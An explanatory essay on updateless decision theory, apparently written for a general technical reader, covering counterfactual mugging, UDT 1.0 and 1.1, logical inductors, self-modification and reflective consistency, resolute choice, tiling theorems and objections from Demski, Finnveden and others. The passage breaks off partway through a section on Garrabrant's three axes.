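# Is updatelessness doomed? The objections to updateless decision theory

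## Updateless decision theory and the claim that it is doomed

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed in 2009 on the discussion forum LessWrong. Under most theories of choice, an agent picks the action that looks best given everything it has observed. A UDT agent instead follows whichever rule for choosing actions looked best before it observed anything, even if its observations now favor a different action. The idea gained support among researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the theory of safe advanced AI and wanted an account of good decisions that a machine could apply to itself.

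Some of those researchers later came to doubt that the idea works. In a conversation that Rob Bensinger (2021) published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, MIRI's Abram Demski said that "updatelessness is doomed" is a "reasonable view" and that he had held it at times. The remark could refer to several different objections, and telling them apart requires a few terms from probability and a closer look at the theory.

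### Priors, policies and expected utility

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking account of any observation. Suppose someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn holding five red and five white. The prior probability that the second ball is red is 1/2. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so the probability falls to 4/9. This revision is called Bayesian updating. The agent discards every course of events that the observation contradicts and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. The probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e* is P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*). A branch is a course of events to which the prior gives some probability, and it remains a branch of that prior after the evidence rules it out.

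The agent calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The option may be a single action or a policy, which is a rule that fixes an action for each observation the agent might make, such as "Take an umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it at home." An agent that might make any one of *n* observations, and has *k* possible actions after each, has *k* to the power *n* policies to choose from.

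An agent that picks a policy using its prior usually takes the same actions as one that updates on what it observes and then picks an action. The expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation. If the agent's action after an observation affects only the term for that observation, the policy with the largest sum has the best action in every term, and an agent that updates first will choose the same actions. The two methods can lead to different actions when the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another.

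### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes such a case. Omega, a reliable and perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, you would have received $10,000, but only if you are someone who pays the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what you would do on tails even if the coin lands heads and Omega never asks.

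Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, since no money moves on either side of the coin. After tails the sum looks very different. The coin has landed, the $10,000 is out of reach, and paying means losing $100 while refusing costs nothing.

Nesov set up the problem to rule out the easy reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again, so paying can't help your reputation. The coin is deterministic, so there is no significant parallel world in which a luckier copy of you collects the prize. You first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you can't bind yourself in advance, say by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refuse. He left open whether giving up the money for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as "winning".

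His readers disagreed at once. One argument for paying starts from the case where the coin lands heads. Omega tells you that you would have had $10,000, except that you are the sort of person who refuses to pay. You would then wish you were the sort who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails. A reader who disagreed replied that this ignores the facts of the case, because the chance is no longer even and handing over $100 now does not make a past coin more likely to have landed heads. Both sides accept the figure of $4,950 but disagree about whether it still matters to someone who has seen the coin land tails.

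### Dai's theory and its correction

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) answered yes, as a consequence of a general way of choosing. He asked the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, that has access to its own source code. S receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treated the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it, and S may be unsure which of many programs the world is. Choosing Y determines what S returns on input X, and therefore what happens everywhere that S runs on X, including inside the head of anyone who predicts S accurately.

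McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out formally. Let *E* be one complete account of how all the candidate world-programs might run, and let *U*(*E*) be its utility. A function *M* gives the probability of *E* on the supposition that the algorithm returns Y on input X. The algorithm computes

EU(Y) = Σ *M*(X, Y, *E*) × *U*(*E*), summing over every *E*,

and returns the Y with the highest total. There is no step at which the agent uses X to strike out some of the world-programs and rescale the others.

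In Dai's own version of the mugging, the AI starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with nothing in that branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both. The difference is $4,950, the same as Nesov's figure. Omega need not be a perfect predictor. Dai required only that paying make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. With these sums, paying has the higher average payoff if it raises the chance of that prediction by more than one percentage point.

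An updateless agent still uses its observations as inputs to its policy, but they don't change the weights by which it judges the policy. Dai also had his algorithm bet on the urn, with a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to name the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 4/9 after one red ball. An answer after a given run of balls affects the score only in the orders that begin with that run, so here the updateless method reproduces ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

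In 2010 Dai found a fault in his rule. Suppose Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and offers each of them option A or option B. If the copies choose differently, without talking, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing. The original algorithm, on seeing "1", asks what follows from returning A. If it supposes that its twin will return the same letter, A and B are equally worthless. If it supposes that the twin will return the opposite letter, A and B are equally good, so it may as well say A, and the twin, reasoning in the same way from "2", says A too. The corrected version, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside at first and ranks whole mappings from inputs to outputs. There are four of them. Two earn the money, the algorithm breaks the tie between those two in the same way in both copies, and each copy then looks up its own number in the mapping. McAllister's formula changes accordingly,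 with a mapping *f* in place of the pair X and Y:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).

The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, describes a case where UDT 1.0 can make a plainly worse choice than UDT 1.1. An agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other side chooses differently. UDT 1.0 may take the $10 if its prior leads it to expect the simulation to do the same. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and takes the $20. In 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein's survey of the field for MIRI, presented the choice of whole policies as one of two recent insights worth building on. Below, "UDT" means UDT 1.1.

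### Causal, evidential and updateless

Philosophers had been arguing since the 1960s about how an agent should work out what follows from its choice, which is a different question but easily confused with this one. Under causal decision theory, the agent counts only what the choice causes, while under evidential decision theory it counts whatever the choice is evidence for.

Newcomb's problem is the standard test for decision theories. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box. An evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box, because people who do so can expect $990,000, while people who take both can expect $11,000. A causal reasoner takes both,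 because the contents are already fixed and taking the transparent box as well adds $1,000 either way.

That dispute does not settle the mugging. Once the coin has landed tails, paying neither causes any gain nor gives evidence of one, and so a causal and an evidential reasoner both refuse. They do differ earlier on. According to abramdemski and JoshuaFox, an evidential reasoner would agree to pay at any time before learning how the coin fell, so long as it regards its choice as strongly correlated with Omega's simulation. A causal reasoner would agree only before Omega had scanned it, since after the scan its decision can no longer affect Omega's copy. (Both can end up paying even after tails if they think they might themselves be the copy inside Omega's simulation. The standard version of the puzzle leaves that thought out.)

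Whether to update is a separate choice from how to assess consequences, and in principle any combination is possible. Dai leaned towards assessing consequences evidentially. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, whose unpublished contents Dai was partly trying to guess, is closer to the causal approach, and its agent thinks of itself as controlling every instance of its algorithm. But the theory is updateful, meaning that the agent chooses using beliefs it has revised on everything observed so far, and the agent does not pay Omega. The objections to updatelessness would still apply if the older dispute between evidential and causal decision theory were settled in favour of either side.

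### Who gains from ignoring an observation

The mugging is a hard case for UDT because the agent who pays gets nothing. In other problems, an agent does better in its actual situation by setting aside something it knows. Demski distinguished these two kinds of problem in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018).

His example of the easier kind is Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed in 2010. The predictor has less computing power than the agent, so she relies on a general understanding of how it makes decisions instead of a detailed simulation. The agent can simulate her completely. It runs the simulation to learn whether the opaque box contains $1 million, treats the answer as fixed, and takes both boxes. The predictor understands the agent well enough to foresee this, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. A less powerful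 agent that couldn't run the simulation might have got the $1 million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) presents Vladimir Slepnev's formal model of the problem. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The predictor searches only for shorter proofs, but in ZFC, the much stronger axioms of set theory. If she were to predict one box, the agent could verify this by tracing her computation, prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and take both. If she predicts two boxes, the agent can prove that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. She can prove all of this in ZFC, so she leaves the box empty. When the two swap proof systems, the agent takes one box and finds it full. A commenter on the post pointed out that in the losing case the agent's axioms are too weak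 to prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would yield nothing but can't prove that it would yield the million.

An agent can avoid this problem by fixing its policy before it runs the simulation. The predictor can foresee the policy "Take one box, whatever the simulation shows", so an agent that adopts it collects $1,000,000. Demski called such cases all-upside because the agent that makes the decision also profits from it. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside because the profit goes to a possible self in the heads branch, which the deciding agent no longer believes in. How large that profit looks depends entirely on the prior.

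One reader objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both all-upside and mixed-upside cases. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that sees an empty box and takes only that box makes its own situation impossible. The reply in the thread treated both cases as commitments. A commitment removes possibilities, which is certainly an improvement in an all-upside case but part of a gamble in a mixed-upside case. That seems to rescue the distinction. It also explains why the distinction matters for the objections to UDT, since an agent needs odds to evaluate a gamble and must have some basis for them. Replying to another comment, Demski wrote that all-upside updatelessness is roughly what we want, and that the mixed kind "falls apart" once the agent is uncertain about mathematics. He thought a theory could secure the first without the second. The doubts about UDT mainly concern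 the mixed kind.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Textbook probability theory doesn't allow an agent to be unsure of a theorem. If a statement follows from what the agent already knows, its probability is 1, however long the proof. But a real agent can know the definition of a prime number and have no idea whether a particular thousand-digit number is prime. This is called logical uncertainty, and UDT agents face it because they have to estimate what various programs would do if their own algorithm returned one thing or another. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities (the *M* in McAllister's formulas), but he acknowledged that he had no account of logical uncertainty and marked it as an open problem.

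The best-known proposal since then is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it computes. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced it in 2016. It works like a market in which simulated traders buy and sell bets on sentences, and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices failed to reflect some pattern in the truths of arithmetic, a trader could exploit the pattern, so the prices come to reflect it over time. A large but finite computer could run the algorithm.

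A logical inductor, though, provides a series of belief states, each better informed than the last, while UDT calls for one fixed prior. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed running the inductor for a short time, choosing a policy using its beliefs at that point, and letting the policy determine how to use the inductor's later results. He showed that this handles several of the standard problems, but he did not regard it as a real solution. After a short run, the inductor's beliefs may be so poor that they lead to a terrible policy, but after a long run it may already have settled the fact that the agent was supposed to be updateless about. The approach then fails in counterlogical mugging, where a mathematical fact replaces the coin.

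### What "doomed" could mean

One complaint is that there is no right prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post of July 2009, asked where the two 0.5s in Nesov's sum come from. They come from Omega's word that the coin was fair, but an agent with a different prior could use different numbers, and UDT would have it act on those. With Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy only if the prior gives heads a probability above 1 in 101. The prior also has to cover offers that nobody has made. A reader of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the prior makes No-mega likely enough (about one chance in three, against two in three for Omega), refusing is the better policy. An updateless agent can't update on Omega's actual presence, though most people feel that this presence ought to settle the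 matter. The agent will pay only if its prior already made Omega the likelier of the two.

"Doomed" could also mean that no agent with limited computing power can carry the theory out, whatever the right prior is. This is the difficulty with logical inductors. Demski commented in 2018 that getting the original conception to work with them is "difficult at best, and may be outright impossible". The question was still open in 2026, when a commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* referred readers to a 2023 draft by Martín Soto on why updatelessness about logic appears to be metaphysically impossible.

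Or it could mean that rationality never required updatelessness. On this view, someone who refuses Omega after tails makes no mistake, because the $4,950 belongs to a choice that nobody faces any more. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made the related argument that a choice can be the rational one even though the people who make it end up poorer. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He was criticizing their theory, not Dai's, but anyone who accepts his point can grant all the arithmetic of the mugging and still refuse to pay the $100.

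These complaints need different replies. A perfect method for setting priors would not help an agent that can't compute with them, and neither a better prior nor a faster computer would persuade someone who thinks the agent should have updated. Demski's remark belongs with the first two complaints. He went on to say that if updatelessness is doomed, we have to find some other way to get an agent to pay in counterfactual mugging, so he still thought paying was the right answer.

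## The argument that a consistent agent must be updateless

The strongest argument for paying Omega starts from what an agent would choose before the coin is tossed. Suppose an agent updates on everything it observes and maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way. It knows that Omega will play Nesov's game with it tomorrow, and it can edit its own code today. If it leaves the code alone, it will refuse to pay after tails, Omega will foresee the refusal, and the agent will get nothing however the coin lands. If it adds a line that makes it pay, the game has an expected value of $4,950, so it adds the line.

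Someone who holds an updateful theory already accepts every step of this reasoning. The coin hasn't landed, so everyone agrees that heads has a probability of one half. The agent makes the edit before Omega examines it, and the edit's effects lie in the future, so causal and evidential reasoners both approve of it. The reasoning doesn't depend on any intuition in favour of paying after tails.

The agent would want such an edit in many cases besides Omega's game. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) mentions mutually assured destruction. The threat of retaliation prevents an attack only if the enemy believes it, and an agent that updates has no reason to carry out a costly retaliation once it has been attacked. Before the attack, it would therefore like to be an agent that retaliates.

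The agent could patch such cases one at a time, but it would have to foresee them all and decide today what to do in each. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (EDT is evidential decision theory) argues for a broader edit. The agent's future self may have more computing power and be better placed to work out the best action. The present agent should therefore leave the choice to its future self, but make that self choose by the present agent's standards. The commenter expects this situation to be common, and infers that most agents in the universe at any given moment will descend from agents that made themselves updateless or were built that way.

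Decision theorists in this tradition call an agent reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding. The updateful agent fails that test. A commenter on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* concluded that "full updatelessness is forced by reflective consistency", and added that studying inconsistent theories is a waste of time because "an AI won't keep them for long". Demski answered that reflective consistency and uncertainty about mathematics might turn out to be incompatible. The right theory might then have to be reflectively consistent without being fully updateless in cases like the mugging. "Or perhaps we will have to give up reflective consistency", he wrote, and find some other way to get whatever we wanted from it.

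Even without that worry, the edited agent is still not a UDT agent. It judges its future choices by its current beliefs, which already reflect everything it has seen. If Omega tossed a coin yesterday and the agent knows it landed tails, the agent has no reason to edit itself into paying, because its current beliefs imply that paying just loses $100. A causal reasoner's edit covers even fewer cases, because it leaves out any predictor that has already examined the agent.

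UDT uses a prior that comes before any observation. The player in Nesov's puzzle first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so they never had a chance to edit themselves in advance. Extending the argument from the self-editing agent to this player requires a further premise, that an agent should act as it would have arranged to act if someone had given it the opportunity. The designer of an AI can avoid this premise by building the machine to be updateless from the start, but then the designer has to pick the prior.

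### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers and economists have their own literature on agents whose later choices spoil their earlier plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a case by Gregory Kavka (1983) that closely resembles the mugging. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You keep the money even if you don't drink. By the afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see this now, which makes it hard to form the intention, and Kavka rules out using hypnotists or side bets to help you form it.

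One response is sophisticated choice. A sophisticated agent predicts its own future choices, reasoning backwards from the last one, and plans around them. In the toxin puzzle, it foresees that it won't drink, concludes that it can't sincerely intend to, and gives up on the million. In the mugging, it foresees that it will refuse to pay after tails, so it never plans to pay. A naive agent would plan to pay and then back out. The sophisticated agent always does what it planned, so it is dynamically consistent in the usual academic sense. An agent can therefore be consistent in this sense and still refuse Omega, so the case for updatelessness needs more than consistency over time.

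When a reader raised this point in an online discussion, Wei Dai proposed a different test, asking whether an agent that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory would keep the one it has. A sophisticated agent that hears about the game before the toss would not. It is consistent, because it correctly forecasts that it will refuse to pay, but it would give up almost $4,950 to become an agent that pays.

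A sophisticated agent fails a stricter notion of dynamic consistency. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states it as the principle that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. Roughly, a plan is choosable if you could rationally settle on it in advance while being sure that you would follow it. The plan to pay Omega is choosable before the toss, but an agent that updates can't rationally implement it after tails.

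Resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book, takes the opposite approach. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even when it would do better to abandon the plan. It drinks the toxin and pays Omega. UDT is similar but doesn't require the agent to have made a plan, so a UDT agent pays in Nesov's version too.

A resolute agent's earlier plan might give it a reason to pay after tails, or the agent might just have the willpower to act against its reasons. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes willpower from another way of binding oneself, in which the agent has extra acts available that lead directly to the outcome of a chosen plan. An agent that can edit its code has such acts.

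Meacham criticizes an argument by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. No single piece makes the difference between finitely many and infinitely many, so she does better by accepting each one, whatever she does about the rest. She eats the whole apple and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could, she would bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with standard decision theory and that Eve merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself. The general claim, which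 Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a bad result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

If the Binding Principle is right, a defender of updating can accept the whole self-modification argument. An updateful agent that can edit itself will do so and collect $4,950 on average, and one that can't is unlucky to lack the ability. Meacham rejects the principle, arguing that it has the same faults as an earlier principle about mixed acts, which leave the choice between options to chance. On both views, an AI that can edit itself will do so. The dispute matters for whether the agent was making a mistake before the edit.

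A story by Derek Parfit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why these questions can have different answers. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he complies, so he swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. He reels around the room, begging the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, but nobody would say that this makes what the man does under its influence rational too.

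Someone who refuses Omega can likewise say of the edit that becoming a payer was sensible yesterday even though paying is still a mistake today. A defender of UDT will reply that the edited agent isn't confused, since it is carrying out a policy with good reasons behind it. The two sides disagree about whether those are still reasons for the agent after the coin lands tails. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats these reasons as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory.

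### Theories that recommend themselves

Philosophers have discussed a version of Dai's test since at least Brian Skyrms's 1982 work on causal decision theory. Pettigrew (2023) defines it precisely in *On choosing how to choose*. A decision theory is self-recommending if it counts itself among the permissible options when you use it to choose a decision theory. Otherwise it is self-undermining.

Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If one were, its verdicts about what is permissible would all be true, including the verdict that using it is impermissible. But it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use the correct account of rationality, which contradicts that verdict. He sets aside theories that are too complicated for the agent to apply. The argument is about single decisions, so it doesn't depend on treating a person's earlier and later selves as one agent,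 which some philosophers refuse to do.

He then proves that ordinary expected utility theory passes. You know that you will face some decision problem *D*, but not which one, and you assign the possible problems probabilities μ(*D*). Let *EU*(*D*) be the option that maximizes expected utility in *D*, and *T*(*D*) the option that a rival theory picks. By definition, *EU*(*D*) has at least as high an expected utility as *T*(*D*) in every problem, and so it does on average:

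Σ μ(*D*) × Exp(*EU*(*D*)) ≥ Σ μ(*D*) × Exp(*T*(*D*)).

Several rivals fail, including many versions of Lara Buchak's theory for people who dislike risk.

This seems to favor the updateful agent, and an older theorem by I. J. Good, which inspired Pettigrew's approach, seems to favor it even more strongly. Good showed in 1967 that an agent offered free evidence before a decision can expect to do at least as well by taking it and updating on it before choosing as by choosing without it. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a patient has one of two illnesses, with probabilities of 40% and 60%. The first medicine is worth 9 against the first illness and 3 against the second, so its expected value is 5.4. The second medicine is worth 0 and 10, so its expected value is 6. If a free test could identify the illness, the patient would take the right medicine each time and expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.6,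 so they would want their later self to update on the result.

Neither result applies to the mugging. Pettigrew's proof credits a theory only with the utility of the option it picks in the situation that actually arises. When Omega's coin lands heads, the player makes no choice, but receives $10,000 or nothing depending on what the player's theory would have picked after tails. The proof covers Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which the state of the world is independent of the option chosen. Pettigrew leaves open whether the causal and evidential versions recommend themselves.

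A reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* thought that Savage's framework favors UDT. Savage's theorem applies to any options that are functions from what the agent doesn't control to what it cares about, and a whole policy is such a function. In the mugging, the agent doesn't control the coin, the coin is independent of the policy, and the policy of paying has the higher expected utility. This argument will not persuade someone who holds that a player who has seen tails is choosing an act and can no longer choose a policy.

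If a theory recommends itself, that is only weak evidence that it is correct. A theory that permits everything recommends itself, as Pettigrew notes, and so does the rule of always choosing the option with the best worst case. An updateful theory that recommends changing itself before the toss has a problem by Pettigrew's standard, but that doesn't show that UDT is correct. Someone would first have to show that UDT recommends itself, and even then the case for UDT would need more evidence.

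### Tiling theorems for UDT

There is a quick argument that UDT is reflectively consistent. A UDT agent already follows the policy that its prior ranks highest, so it has nothing to gain by changing itself. A comment in the thread under *Two Types* called UDT the "trivial solution" to reflective consistency for this reason. But in 2024 Demski wrote, in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, and that its stability was "only a conjecture". A tiling theorem gives conditions under which an agent is not motivated to change some property of itself over time, so that the property repeats from one stage of the agent to the next like tiles on a floor.

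Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for these agents because it implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that relies on such a system therefore has trouble proving that a successor relying on the same system is safe to build. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he offered no positive result. In March 2025 Demski and colleagues set out to provide one for UDT, with proofs they describe as mathematical sketches.

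Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which ranks whole policies. Some policies include actions by which the agent modifies itself. For each of these, Demski and colleagues construct an "effective policy" that looks the same from outside and involves no modification. Imagine a robot that might rewire itself with a soldering iron so as to be forced to pay Omega tomorrow. Under the effective policy, the robot only pretends to use the soldering iron, and tomorrow it pays of its own accord. The theorem needs one assumption, Policy Fairness: two policies with the same effective behavior have the same expected utility. If π is any self-modifying policy and eff(π) its effective policy, then

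EU(π) = EU(eff(π)).

For every policy that involves self-modification there is an equally good one that doesn't, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Any tiling theorem needs some assumption of fairness, because otherwise the world could reward agents for rewriting themselves. Demski and colleagues count it as fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could have walked another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python. The discussion under *Two Types* had already touched on this. If Omega threatens everything you value unless you turn yourself into some other agent, you will probably do it, but that doesn't show that your way of deciding was inconsistent. A commenter there suggested a narrower definition, in which an agent is reflectively inconsistent if it regrets decisions that result from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal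 operation. The updateful agent is still inconsistent in the mugging by that definition, because seeing how a coin landed is part of normal operation.

Demski and colleagues were not very satisfied with their first theorem, because UDT 1.1 settles everything in a single calculation and so leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. A realistic agent has to do new thinking when it reaches a new situation, and it can't know in advance what it will conclude. They wanted a theorem that allows for this, so they went back to UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time.

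UDT 1.0 has a reason to rewrite itself when it might fail to coordinate with itself, as Dai's two numbered copies did. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. This condition requires that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions, taken singly, to be at least as good. Under Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

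Their third theorem replaces it with more detailed assumptions about how the agent reasons:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force any further modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: forcing a later action has the same expected utility as only pretending to force it and then taking that later action anyway.
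- Faith in Joint Argmax: when the agent considers a pair of decisions and supposes that its own maximizing will settle one of them, it expects to do at least as well as under the best specific pair of actions.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action it will judge best on its own is also part of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will decide by UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will decide.

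The proof shows that for any self-modifying action, some action without self-modification is at least as good. By Fine-Grained Fairness, modifying is worth the same as pretending to modify and later taking the action that the modification would have forced. That is worth no more than making the best available choice now and taking the best later action to go with it. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can replace the specific later action with "whatever maximizes the pair" and expect no less. By Action Coordination, this is the same as whatever UDT 1.0 will choose, and the agent already knows that it will choose by UDT 1.0.

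This result is better because the agent's trust in its later self comes from knowing how that self decides, but the result has drawbacks. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call the limits on self-modification severe, though they expect that someone can weaken them. The proof also requires the agent to hold probabilities about its own probabilities, and the known methods for doing that without contradiction are not computationally feasible. For an agent that is uncertain about mathematics, Demski and colleagues have only a conjecture.

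All three theorems also compare policies by a single fixed prior and don't consider an agent that suspects its prior is bad. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski predicted that an agent with a broad prior will probably modify itself "out of ignorance", because it can see that UDT has trouble learning. He considered the objection that, by an agent's own calculations, its beliefs are always the best ones to have, and answered that this holds only against rival beliefs that the agent can write out in full. Alice can consistently think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, or that her own will be more accurate next year, as long as she doesn't know those beliefs in detail.

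### Finnveden's counterexample

*When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, by Lukas Finnveden, describes a case in which an agent that can choose its successor does not choose an updateless one. Alice and Bob each build an agent, and the two agents then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can build a "defect-bot", which never pays, or UEDT, an updateless evidential agent that uses Alice's prior to work out what follows from its own choice. Bob has the same options, and Alice thinks he is equally likely to take either. Neither side can observe or predict what the other does. By Alice's prior, two UEDT agents would almost certainly act alike, because they run similar algorithms. But her own choice of what to build gives her no evidence about what Bob will build or what his agent will do.

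If Alice builds a UEDT agent, it will reason that its paying is strong evidence that Bob's agent pays too, if Bob also built a UEDT agent. It values paying at −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and refusing at about $0, so it pays.

Alice's calculation is different because her decision about what to build is no evidence about Bob's side. She expects to receive the same amount from his agent whichever agent she builds. Building UEDT would cost her a dollar, so she builds the defect-bot.

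Alice follows evidential decision theory, so the example directly shows only that an evidential agent doesn't turn itself into UEDT. Finnveden argues that she would prefer a successor that gathers evidence about which agents her choice was correlated with when she made it, and that helps those agents. A comment under *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* extended the point to agents that are updateless from the start, and concluded that Demski's conjecture about UDT's stability is probably false. A UEDT agent's decision on Tuesday is separate from its decision on Monday and, by the same prior, may correlate with facts that Monday's decision doesn't. The agent then has a reason on Monday to stop its later self from acting on those correlations.

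Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, so the useful question is when an agent tiles. He thought that ruling out the counterexample requires assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. He agreed that this was a big assumption, but it was the kind he expected to need, since UDT has always assumed that outcomes depend on an agent's policy and not on the mental steps behind it. He did not think the counterexample did much damage to the spirit of UDT.

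The theorems of the following year do depend on such an assumption, Fine-Grained Fairness, under which forcing a later action is worth the same as taking it unforced. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob's agent will pay if it is a UEDT. Building the defect-bot, which forces a refusal, is then worth 0.5 × $10 = $5 to her. An unforced refusal by her own UEDT is worth nothing, because it is evidence that Bob's UEDT refuses as well. Fine-Grained Fairness requires these two values to be equal.

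How much this matters depends on why the agent's choices are connected to the rest of the world. Nesov's Omega cares only whether you pay after tails, and a payment you forced on yourself last week counts as much as one you decide on today, so the assumption is reasonable there. Finnveden's example, which excludes prediction, does not undermine the original argument about the mugging. He adds that if Alice and Bob could each see what the other had built, UEDT would be a much better choice than the defect-bot.

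The assumption is much less plausible when the connection comes only from similar reasoning. The commenter asked Demski to compare two decisions. In the first, a person decides whether to program an early AI to take some action. In the second, the same AI, a thousand years later and running on a computer the size of Jupiter, decides whether to take it. The person's decision presumably correlates mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the AI's with those of other superintelligences. It would be surprising if the two sets of correlations matched. The commenter would not rely on the assumption in practice, but thought a proper defense of it would be very interesting.

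Demski uses such assumptions to check that a theory behaves sanely in easy cases. If UDT stops tiling without them but still chooses a sensible successor, he would count that as a success, and he thinks it quite plausible that UDT needs a more general form. This claim is more modest than the one in the 2018 reply. Alice can change herself and reasons without error, but she still does not want to become updateless.

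## Garrabrant and Demski: right for an ideal reasoner, doubtful for a real one

Demski's remark about doom came late in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. The exchange began when Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, asked for a case in which functional decision theory (the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper) and an updateless version of evidential decision theory give different verdicts. Demski, Garrabrant and Bensinger answered for MIRI. They did not fully agree on whether functional decision theory has to be updateless, and Garrabrant sorted the theories along three axes.

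### The three axes

The first axis concerns what an agent takes itself to be. An agent that identifies with its body controls only that body, while one that identifies with its algorithm controls whatever the algorithm's output controls, everywhere the algorithm runs. Suppose an exact copy of you stands at a whiteboard light-years away. On the algorithm view, when you choose what to write on your own board, you also choose what appears on the copy's. This had seemed somehow magical to Carlsmith, and *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, which is addressed to him, attributes his sense of oddness to a faulty framing.

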